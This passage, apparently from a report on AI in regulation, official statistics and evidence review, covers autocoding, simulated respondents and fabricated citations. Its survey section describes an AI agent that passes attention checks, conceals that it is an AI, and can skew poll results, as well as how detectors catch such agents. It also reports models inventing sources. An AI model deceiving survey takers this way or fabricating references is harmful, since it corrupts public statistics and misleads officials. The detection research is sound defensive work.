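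As with AstraZeneca's screening software, it is reasonable to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. A false alarm leads to a laboratory test, but nobody is likely to test an impurity that both programs have cleared.

M7 approves a type of method rather than a particular program, so developers can improve their software without asking regulators to amend the guideline. This makes it more flexible than the AIM-NASH opinion, but each company must still justify the programs it used, so reviewers have more work to do on each application.

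### Other uses and newer versions

A small company can use a shared, approved tool without paying for a 1,501-biopsy study, and regulators can more easily compare trials that measure disease in the same way. But people may also trust the tool for purposes that nobody reviewed.

The EMA's opinion covers using AIM-NASH only to score biopsies in MASH trials, alongside a pathologist, although the headline of the agency's announcement called it a tool "to diagnose inflammatory liver disease". A hospital that used the tool for diagnosis would see many more patients with mild disease or none, whom PathAI's study barely included. The study's error rates might not apply to them, just as the 2% false positive rate in the benefits example did not apply to a different group of claimants.

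Trials that use the same AI tool can also share its mistakes. When two pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same slide, their weighted kappa was at least 0.9 for every feature, mostly because both accepted the same scores from the tool. Two trials that used it could agree for the same reason. Regulators should therefore want some MASH trials to keep an independent human reading of at least a sample of slides.

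The approved version could also become outdated. PathAI could train a more accurate model next year, but the EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification opinion. The agency expects each drug company that uses the tool to document every change, including minor ones, when it applies to sell its drug. Each update therefore reduces the benefit of a single review, and a cautious company might keep using an older, less accurate version to avoid the paperwork.

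Freezing the tool does not protect it from data drift either, and the EMA warned that PathAI's procedure for managing changes might not fully address this. PathAI has promised to monitor the tool and report significant problems. It would be better if the regulator kept a set of graded slides that PathAI has never seen, added new ones each year, and ran every version on them. The regulator could then approve a good update in weeks and would notice if the old version were getting worse.

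### Examining generative AI like a doctor

A fixed set of test slides suits a tool that returns four grades much better than it suits a chatbot, because patients can ask a chatbot anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, quoted by DHInsights, says that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for these devices.

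The FDA's main idea is to assess competency, loosely following how doctors train. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a developer would first run benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirm the results in clinical use. The FDA would expect more from devices that have greater clinical significance or act with more autonomy. After approval, developers might have to monitor both their own product and the general-purpose model it is built on.

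The comparison with doctors supports testing in stages and continued supervision, but it is a weaker reason to trust a good exam result. A doctor who passes a difficult exam can nearly always do the easy parts of the job, but Kelly and colleagues found that leading models could fail one version of an easy question while getting close variants right. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor's abilities usually change slowly. A device would therefore need to be re-examined whenever its underlying model changed, even if its maker had changed nothing else.

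*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper asks 26 questions, some of them about master files for general-purpose models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that other companies can refer to in their applications without seeing it. Such files could bring back some of the advantages of a single review, and a similar system for drugs would help a company whose language model supplier will not share its training details. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

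## Using AI to produce official statistics

A statistical agency judges its own evidence, so it can usually use an AI model without a review like the one PathAI went through. Most of the models agencies use do coding, which means sorting people's written answers into standard categories so the agency can count them.

### Coding injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics receives over 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year. Each report needs codes for occupation, nature of injury, body part, event and the source of the injury, such as the wet floor a janitor slipped on. Some also need a code for a secondary source.

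The reports are short and often misspelled. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of "lansaper" for "landscaper", and notes that a man falling on a car is different from a car falling on a man. The bureau's first program relied mostly on which words appeared, so it handled differences in word order badly. In 2018 the bureau switched to a neural network that accounts for word order, and in 2021 to one that another organisation had already trained on a large body of text.

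*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* describes how the bureau tested an early version of the network on 1,000 reports from 2011. Three experts in different regions coded each report without seeing its original codes, and the national office settled their disagreements. The bureau then compared the resulting codes with the network's and with the originals, which people had assigned and reviewed.

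| Code | Original human coding, % correct | Network, % correct | Share of codes assigned automatically, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 78.6 | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 91.1 | 72% |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 91.9 | 82% |
| Event | 52.4 | 69.8 | 81% |
| Source | 62.8 | 75.8 | 84% |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | 85.0 | 79% |

The network made 39% fewer errors than people, averaged across the six codes. Many of the remaining errors were near misses. When the bureau compared only the first two digits of the event code, the network was right 86.7% of the time and people 82.1%. Both did much worse on rare codes. On a score out of 100 that weights every injury type equally, the network got 54.0 and people got 38.2.

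The program also estimates the probability that each code is correct, and the bureau uses the code only if that probability is above a cutoff. Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that staff try every cutoff from 0% to 100%, use human codes for the cases below each one, and see which combination of program and human codes best matches the experts' codes.

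In 2014 the program assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes in the other categories. By 2019 it was assigning 71% to 94% of codes in every category, but Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that its share of injury-type codes later fell twice. In 2020 the share fell from 94% to 73%. Employers reported about 429,000 respiratory illnesses that year, up from 11,000 the year before, according to the bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), and the program had probably been trained on few similar cases. In the 2023 survey the share fell from 95% to 72%, as the bureau adopted a new classification of injuries. If these explanations are right, the cutoff worked as intended by sending unfamiliar cases to people.

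### Language models in statistical offices

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks people to describe their job and their employer's business, and collects over 2 million such descriptions a year. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns industry and occupation codes to these answers. The bureau built it on Meta's language model Llama and introduced it in late 2025. The program chooses codes from official lists, so it cannot invent one. It also uses each answer to interpret the other. For example, if the employer is a hospital, the person probably works in healthcare.

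The bureau set the cutoff at 82%, which gave an error rate of about 6%, the highest it allows its clerks. The new program can assign both codes in 52% of cases, up from 28% with the old one, which saves clerks about 500,000 cases a year. The new program takes six hours to run instead of 20 minutes.

Many other offices are still experimenting. Zambia's statistical agency is testing language models on job descriptions from its labour force survey, according to IGC's *Artificial intelligence in national statistics*. Statistics Netherlands' *Large Language Models at CBS* (2025) covers a chat and programming assistant and some specialised research. In Denmark, *Using Large Language Models to Streamline and Enhance R&D Surveys* describes using language models to turn Eurostat's loosely written data checks into precise rules, with experts making the final decisions. Engdahl's *WP12 LLM prototype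 A* (2026) describes prototypes that a European project built at a 2025 hackathon in Lisbon.

### Why accurate coding can give a wrong total

Suppose 100 injury reports give the worker's job only as "firefighter/paramedic", and 60 of the workers are firefighters. A program that picks the likelier answer will code all 100 as firefighters. It will be right 60 times, which is the best anyone could do from those words, but the published figures will show 100 injured firefighters and no paramedics. A program that chose "firefighter" at random 60% of the time and "paramedic" otherwise would code only about 52 reports correctly, but its totals would be about right.

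The same problem affects a simple yes-or-no question. Suppose an agency wants to know what share of injuries involve ladders, and the true share is 5%. Its program has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The share it reports will be:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

If 5% of injury reports involve ladders, and a program finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the estimated share is 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. Among 10,000 reports, the program finds 450 of the 500 ladder injuries and wrongly adds 475 others. It nearly doubles the count of ladder injuries even though it codes almost 95% of the reports correctly.

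Another program might find only 250 of the ladder injuries and wrongly add 250 others. It would also code 95% of reports correctly, but its total would be right. An agency therefore can't judge its total from overall accuracy alone and needs to know whether the errors cancel out.

If the agency knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

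The corrected estimate here is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 5%. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes. If the agency had measured the false positive rate as 4%, it would have published 6.1%, and if it had measured 6%, it would have published 3.9%.

The rates also have to stay the same after the agency measures them. Suppose employers start writing clearer reports and the false positive rate falls from 5% to 3%, so that the program flags 7.35% of reports. An agency still using the old rates would publish a share of about 2.8%, and might announce that ladder injuries had nearly halved even though only the writing had changed.

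The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) describes a similar problem. A planned change in coding procedures moved many people into a catch-all category of office workers in the 2024 data, so the category's rise was probably not a real change in the workforce. The bureau adjusted its procedures, but the problem continued into the first months of 2025. The notice does not attribute the problem to AI, and the Llama-based program came later. But introducing a new model also changes coding procedures, and a model can make the same mistake on every similar answer, whereas the mistakes of many clerks may partly cancel out.

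### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of relying on old error rates, an agency can measure the program's errors on the data it is about to publish. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this. The agency runs the model on every record and averages the predictions. People then label a random sample of the same records, and the agency adds the average difference between their labels and the predictions:

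estimate = average prediction for all records + average of (label − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the program flags 9.25% of 200,000 reports as ladder injuries. People label 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 52 ladder injuries, while the program flagged 94 in the same sample. The program overcounted by 42 in 1,000 in the sample, or 4.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.25% minus 4.2 points, or 5.05%.

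The agency can calculate a valid confidence interval for this estimate no matter how inaccurate the model is. Because the sample is random, the model's average error in the sample differs from its average error in all the records only by chance, and the agency can use the sample to estimate how large that difference is likely to be. If the model flagged reports at random, its average error would be large, but the agency could still estimate that error from the sample.

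A bad model can still make the interval wider. *PPI++* (2023) notes that with inaccurate predictions the original method can do worse than ignoring the model and using only the labelled sample. Its solution is to multiply every prediction by a weight, which it chooses from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight does the same job as *b* in PROCOVA. For the ladder example, with 1,000 labels, the 95% margins would be:

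| Method | Program with a 5% false positive rate | Program with a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±1.35 points | ±1.35 points |
| Original method | ±1.40 points | ±0.61 points |
| With the best weight | ±1.04 points | ±0.60 points |

The original method is slightly worse than using no AI when the program has a false positive rate of 5%. The best weight for that program is about 0.48, which makes 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,700. With the better program, 1,000 labels are as informative as about 5,000.

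The guarantee fails if the sample is not random. Both US bureaus send people the cases the program is least sure about. Estimating errors from those cases alone would show little about the program's mistakes in the cases it coded confidently, which go straight into the published total. Staff also need to check a random selection of the confident cases. They can check some types of report more often than others if they know each report's chance of selection and adjust for it.

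The model must not have trained on the labelled records, and the labels must be correct. The bureau's own experts often disagree, and if coders share a mistake, the method will correct the model towards that mistake. Errors in small categories are hard to measure. If an occupation accounts for 1 injury in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 reports will probably contain none, so the agency would learn almost nothing about the injuries the model missed. Labelling also cannot reveal injuries that employers never reported.

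### Quality frameworks and who applies them

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) helps statistical offices develop shared methods. Its quality framework for statistical algorithms covers explainability, accuracy, reproducibility, timeliness and cost. The injury and occupation programs show how these criteria can conflict.

The bureau could see which words most influenced the codes its 2017 network assigned. For one back injury, the network gave extra weight to "strained" and a misspelled diagnosis, which makes sense. But it often put heavy weight on the blank space after the end of the text, which explains nothing to a person checking the code. An agency could require a simpler program, but the bureau's simpler one made more errors.

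Outsiders may be unable to repeat an agency's work even if the agency keeps its own copy of the model and can rerun it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published code for its neural network, but in 2024 Oh said the bureau could not yet share the trained model. President Trump's executive order on science generally asks agencies for this kind of openness.

Timeliness and lower cost are the easiest benefits to demonstrate, but pursuing them can reduce accuracy. The Census Bureau trained its new program on clerks' codes from 2024. If the bureau eventually employs far fewer clerks, it will have fewer new examples for retraining and fewer people to check the results.

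The framework does not set a limit on acceptable error. Eurostat's *An introduction to Large Language Models and their relevance for statistical offices* (2024) explains how the models work and how to use them responsibly, and is not meant to set a limit either. Choi (2026) describes a newer UNECE project that is developing good practice on generative AI, including governance. It links the use of these tools to the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, particularly the need to keep the trust of the people who supply and use the data. Each statistical office still has to turn these principles into tests.

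The White House budget office must approve US federal surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' filing for that approval, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, lists the 2017 paper on the neural network. Officials can therefore read how the bureau tested an earlier program, but they can approve the survey without coding any injuries themselves. Gerard (2026), in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI*, reports that at a meeting held by the National Academies and two statistical bodies, David Matteson of the National Institute of Statistical Sciences objected to asking statisticians to "bless the system" after its deployment.

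None of this is an independent check of the published figures. To its credit, the Census Bureau found and disclosed the problem with office workers itself, but another agency might not look so hard or warn the public as quickly. It would be better for staff from a different statistical agency, under the same confidentiality rules, to code a random sample each year and publish the results for each major category. They would need to code only a few thousand records, far fewer than the 500,000 a year that the Census Bureau's clerks no longer handle.

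### Simulated survey respondents

Coding programs work on answers people have given, but some companies and researchers now use language models to produce the answers too. They describe an imaginary person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds of imaginary people. A "digital twin" is a more detailed version based on information about a particular real person.

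*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of the same study, reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study in which digital twins did not reproduce the views of the people they represented.

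Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. One likely reason is that the model's training text contains many polls on presidential approval. Accuracy on such familiar questions is of little use to a statistical agency, which runs surveys to find out things that nobody has published yet.

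Adding simulated people does not solve the problem. When the researchers increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. For a random sample of real people, the margin of error would have fallen from about 4.4 points to 1.4. An agency that calculated a margin for the 5,000 simulated people as if they were real would greatly overstate its precision. A simulation that is accurate overall can also be inaccurate for small groups. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, a simulation was within 4 points overall on common political questions, but its errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30.

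Verasight, which published both of those studies, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. So does Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans and found that simulating individuals from demographic descriptions tripled the error compared with asking the model directly for the overall result, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

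An election provides a more neutral test because nobody in the industry decides the right answer. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions of the winning margin in 14 races and found a typical error of 8.3 points for simulated data and 6.4 points for averages of real polls. Fourteen races are too few to establish the size of the gap, and the real polls were not very accurate either.

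An agency could still use simulated answers as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, with a random sample of real people to correct them. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts each person's answers. If the correlation between simulated and real answers were 0.3, interviews with 1,000 people would give about the same precision as 1,100 interviews without the simulated answers. The gain is small, but the confidence interval would be valid. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist whose talk Gerard describes, also suggested using simulations to test draft questions before an agency puts them to the public. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) also describes simulated users as helpful for testing how offices communicate.

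### AI agents that answer surveys

An agency that avoids simulated respondents may still survey some without knowing it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program he built to take online surveys. For each survey, the program receives an invented identity, including an age, income, education and home state, and it stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse, and makes and corrects occasional typing mistakes.

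Surveys often include attention checks, questions with obvious answers that careless people and simple bots get wrong. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of 6,000 of them. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit the identity it was given, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

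Westwood also showed that someone could instruct the program to change the result of a poll. If the result was close, this would take few fake answers. For example, if 1,500 real people split 48% to 52% on a question, adding 61 fake respondents who all support the losing side would put that side ahead.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the danger. His program could complete a survey when given the link, but he did not show that it could join a survey platform, pass identity checks and take many surveys undetected. They also complain that he withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still sound, because passing a survey's attention checks matters only if an attacker can get into the survey.

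Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how many online survey respondents look like AI. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that best told the two groups apart. One checked for unnatural typing, and another included instructions in transparent text that people could not see but an AI agent would read.

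Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms, where the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The correction for ladder injuries works here too. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, AI agents made up about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents and about 39.5% of those on the Mechanical Turk service. The detection and false-positive rates could both be different online. People at home may look up answers or paste in text, so the tests could wrongly flag more of them, which would make the true AI share lower. If 6% of real Prolific users fail the tests, there may have been no AI agents among the respondents. Agents that escape the tests would make the true share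 higher.

AI agents can evade these tests, but doing so is expensive. The researchers asked independent experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests detected all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never detected a seventh agent, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests, but that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. That expense would deter someone who wants the payment, but not a government that wants to influence a poll.

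Detecting AI use from the text alone is less reliable. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that AI-writing detectors easily caught simple uses but did little better than chance against agents with a consistent identity. Combining clues about how respondents behaved worked better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take part, so a plain question about AI use is worth including. However, Westwood's instructions were enough to make his program conceal that it was AI.

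Screening out fake respondents can also introduce errors. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of doing this, and one of them, matching people to voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced many apparent bots to people abroad with poor English who took surveys for money.

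Official surveys are better protected against fake respondents than opt-in polls, which anyone can join. An agency usually chooses a random sample of addresses or businesses, so a fraudster cannot sign up a thousand invented people. Fraudsters also have less money to make. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five AI accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only $22 from its own panel, whose members it selects.

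Random selection does not stop a genuine respondent from using a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in one small study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who get this kind of help. Employers could also have a chatbot write their injury reports, which might make the reports easier to code or add plausible details that nobody witnessed. Either change could alter the coding program's error rates, and the bureau would need newly labelled reports to measure them. The labels would not reveal invented details, because the coders would read the same text.

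## Reports, reviews and expert opinions compiled with AI

Someone coding an injury report can't tell whether a chatbot made up a detail in it. Consultants' reports, literature reviews and expert opinions should be easier to check, because they cite sources that anyone can look up. But officials seldom do so, and since 2025 the US and Australian governments and several courts have received documents citing sources that do not exist.

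### How a language model invents a source

A language model writes a reference like any other text, by adding one likely piece after another. References are easy to produce this way because they follow a fixed pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. A famous paper's details appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually correct. But when the training text contains little on a subject, or no paper supports the sentence the model has just written, the model can still complete the pattern with a surname from the right field and a plausible title.

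Faulty AI-generated citations often mix true and false details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that invented references often attach real researchers' names to fictitious titles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes these from citations of real papers that give the wrong authors, year or journal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers also train models in a way that encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% sure.

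A model that searches the web can copy real references instead of inventing them, but training with search tools may lead it to invent more when it can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of Chinese models on advanced mathematics, without internet access. The share of fake references rose in two of the four pairs, in one from 10.2% to 20.1%, and fell in another from 22.2% to 14.7%. But in every pair, the newer model cited so much more that it produced more fake references per answer. The paper suggests that the newer models learned to cite while using search tools and kept citing without them.

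Models also misreport real sources. A one-sentence summary of a long paper leaves out nearly everything, and what it keeps depends on the request as well as the paper. If someone asks for evidence that a treatment works, the summary is more likely to include that claim, even if the paper studied a different treatment.

Expert readers miss these errors too. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found invented references in 50 submissions to a major AI conference after peer reviewers had read them without objecting. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of papers with such references at three language-technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and 77% of reviewers in one survey did not check references thoroughly. An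 invented paper is easy to expose by searching for its title, but only someone who reads the paper will notice a wrong summary of a real one.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong, partial and missing answers. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

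A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Combining the published figures gives a rough estimate of how three models handle 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
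| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon would often be the better choice for compiling a report, because an author knows to look up what was left blank but gets no such warning from a wrong answer.

These rates can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. The questions test recall, so the figures do not measure how often a model with a search tool would invent a source.

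### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on childhood chronic illness that cited more than 500 studies and other sources. NOTUS reporters looked up the references and contacted the supposed authors. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, identified seven sources that did not seem to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had researched the topic but had not written the paper. The journal issue named in the reference contained no such article.

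The report also misused real research. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. It presented a sleep study of college students as a study of children.

Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, explains that the report's fake references had the right format, reputable journals and realistic identification numbers. The strongest sign of AI was that some web links contained "oaicite", a word ChatGPT users have seen in its output. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero.

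Officials began replacing the seven references within hours. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* notes that newspapers then found two more references to non-existent papers and 21 dead links, that the corrections introduced new errors, and that the White House kept changing the report but stopped recording the changes.

Officials found a real source with similar figures for the anxiety claim. They deleted the numbers from a claim that doctors overprescribe in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases but kept the general point. The health department said the substance of the report was unchanged. If so, the nonexistent studies were probably never the basis for its conclusions, and readers have reason to ask how many of the real studies were.

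### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system it uses to enforce jobseekers' obligations worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025. The following month a journalist, tipped off by an academic, asked the department about the report's references. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the press.

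Papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the complaints. Deloitte cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and, according to the complaint, cited it in support of a design that its argument contradicted. Fortune also reported that the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

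Deloitte explained the cause in a letter released by the Department of Finance. Its staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the house style. They had also asked the tools to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Asking a language model to complete a citation is risky because the model will fill a gap whether or not it has the missing detail.

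The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had not disclosed that AI caused the errors. Deloitte sent a corrected version in September and stood by its findings. In its covering letter, it said that the new version mentions the approved code-analysis tool, but did not say that it mentions the tools that caused the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that staff had not followed its review processes. It repaid over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, about 22% of the contract.

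### Expert witnesses

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state offered a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. After the plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that it cited nonexistent articles, Hancock admitted that it cited two and listed the wrong authors for a third. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), Hancock had left placeholders in his draft for citations he meant to add later, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled them in. Deloitte's staff made a similar mistake.

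In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025 and did not let the state file a corrected one. She accepted that he had cited fake sources by mistake and that he stood by his claims, but wrote that citing them "shatters his credibility with this Court". She did not object to his using AI for research. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

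Excluding an expert can decide a case. In August 2026 a federal judge in Tacoma excluded an expert over invented citations and then dismissed the plaintiff's claims for lack of evidence, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports using two AI tools that she said she didn't understand.

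Another federal ruling, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), was more lenient. The judge thought an expert's non-existent sources might justify awarding costs to the defence and letting its lawyers question him at trial about his failure to check them, but not excluding opinions that rested on sound methods. This approach is fairer to a client who did nothing wrong, but it works only if the references are incidental to the opinion, as they would be for an engineer who tested a broken part himself. An opinion based on a survey of published research has little support without its sources.

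A Texas trial that ended in August 2026 concerned a 2020 explosion that killed three people at a Houston factory. Survivors had sued 3M, which was responsible for inspecting the gas detectors, and 3M paid an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, $90,000 for a report. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a document that looked AI-generated and demanded his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). He had told ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" and, after uploading pictures of gas detection equipment, asked it "what am I looking at?"

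CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing 3M claimed ChatGPT had written more than 80% of its expert's report. 3M tried to disqualify the expert, and the plaintiffs called him to testify instead. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs. The AI report may not have made much difference, because another jury had awarded $118 million against 3M over the same explosion nine months earlier, according to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026).

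News reports on the trial do not mention any invented sources. The fault was that Autenrieth had told ChatGPT what to conclude before it wrote the analysis. Checking footnotes could not have revealed this, but the logs did. The New South Wales practice note normally requires experts to attach their prompts, so under that rule the instruction would have been disclosed without a demand from the other side.

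Lawyers' filings can contain invented evidence as well as invented cases. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that New Mexico's highest court held a defence lawyer in contempt in September 2026 for a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up witnesses and police testimony.

In the MAHA, Deloitte, Hancock and 3M cases, journalists, an academic and opposing lawyers found the problem, and all of them were outsiders who could read the document. Few outsiders see a full drug application, because most of it is confidential, so the FDA's reviewers may be the only people able to notice a false reference. The agency's draft guidance also doesn't cover the use of AI to draft submissions.

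### Measuring AI against human reviewers

Models invent references mostly when they write from memory. In a systematic review, the model usually works on papers that someone has given it, which makes invention less likely and errors easier to measure.

Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built otto-SR and compared it with pairs of human reviewers. In screening, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 2.1%, compared with 81.7% and 1.9% for the human reviewers. Among 5,000 records, 50 of them relevant, otto-SR would miss about 2 relevant studies and the human reviewers about 9, while each would wrongly keep about 100 irrelevant ones. In data extraction, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human reviewers 79.7%.

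The researchers also used otto-SR to redo 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. This took two days. For the typical review, the system wrongly excluded no studies and found two that the original team had probably missed. The new data made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

The researchers were testing their own system, and their figures for human reviewers look low. In a 2020 randomised trial, Gartlehner and colleagues found that one person screening abstracts missed about 13% of relevant studies, while two people missed about 3%. The comparison is rough because those figures cover only the abstract stage, but otto-SR's advantage over two careful reviewers may be much smaller than 15 percentage points. It probably does outperform a single tired reviewer.

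Gartlehner and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, tested a more cautious arrangement in six ongoing reviews. A version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, while other reviewers extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method produced each answer then judged 9,341 items from 63 studies. The AI-assisted method was right 91.0% of the time and the human-only method 89.0%, with major error rates of 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Omissions were the most common error with both methods.

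That trial used models that are now well out of date. Its most useful finding is that a person who checks everything a model extracts can still save time.

### Conditions set by Cochrane and NICE

A group of researchers and review organisations has written the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish or support systematic reviews, backed the recommendations in a joint position statement.

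Under the statement, review authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. People must oversee the AI, and its use must not weaken the review's methods. Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies for inclusion. They should name the tool and version, describe what it did, and explain why they think it is good enough for the task. The statement also asks developers to publish information on how well their tools work.

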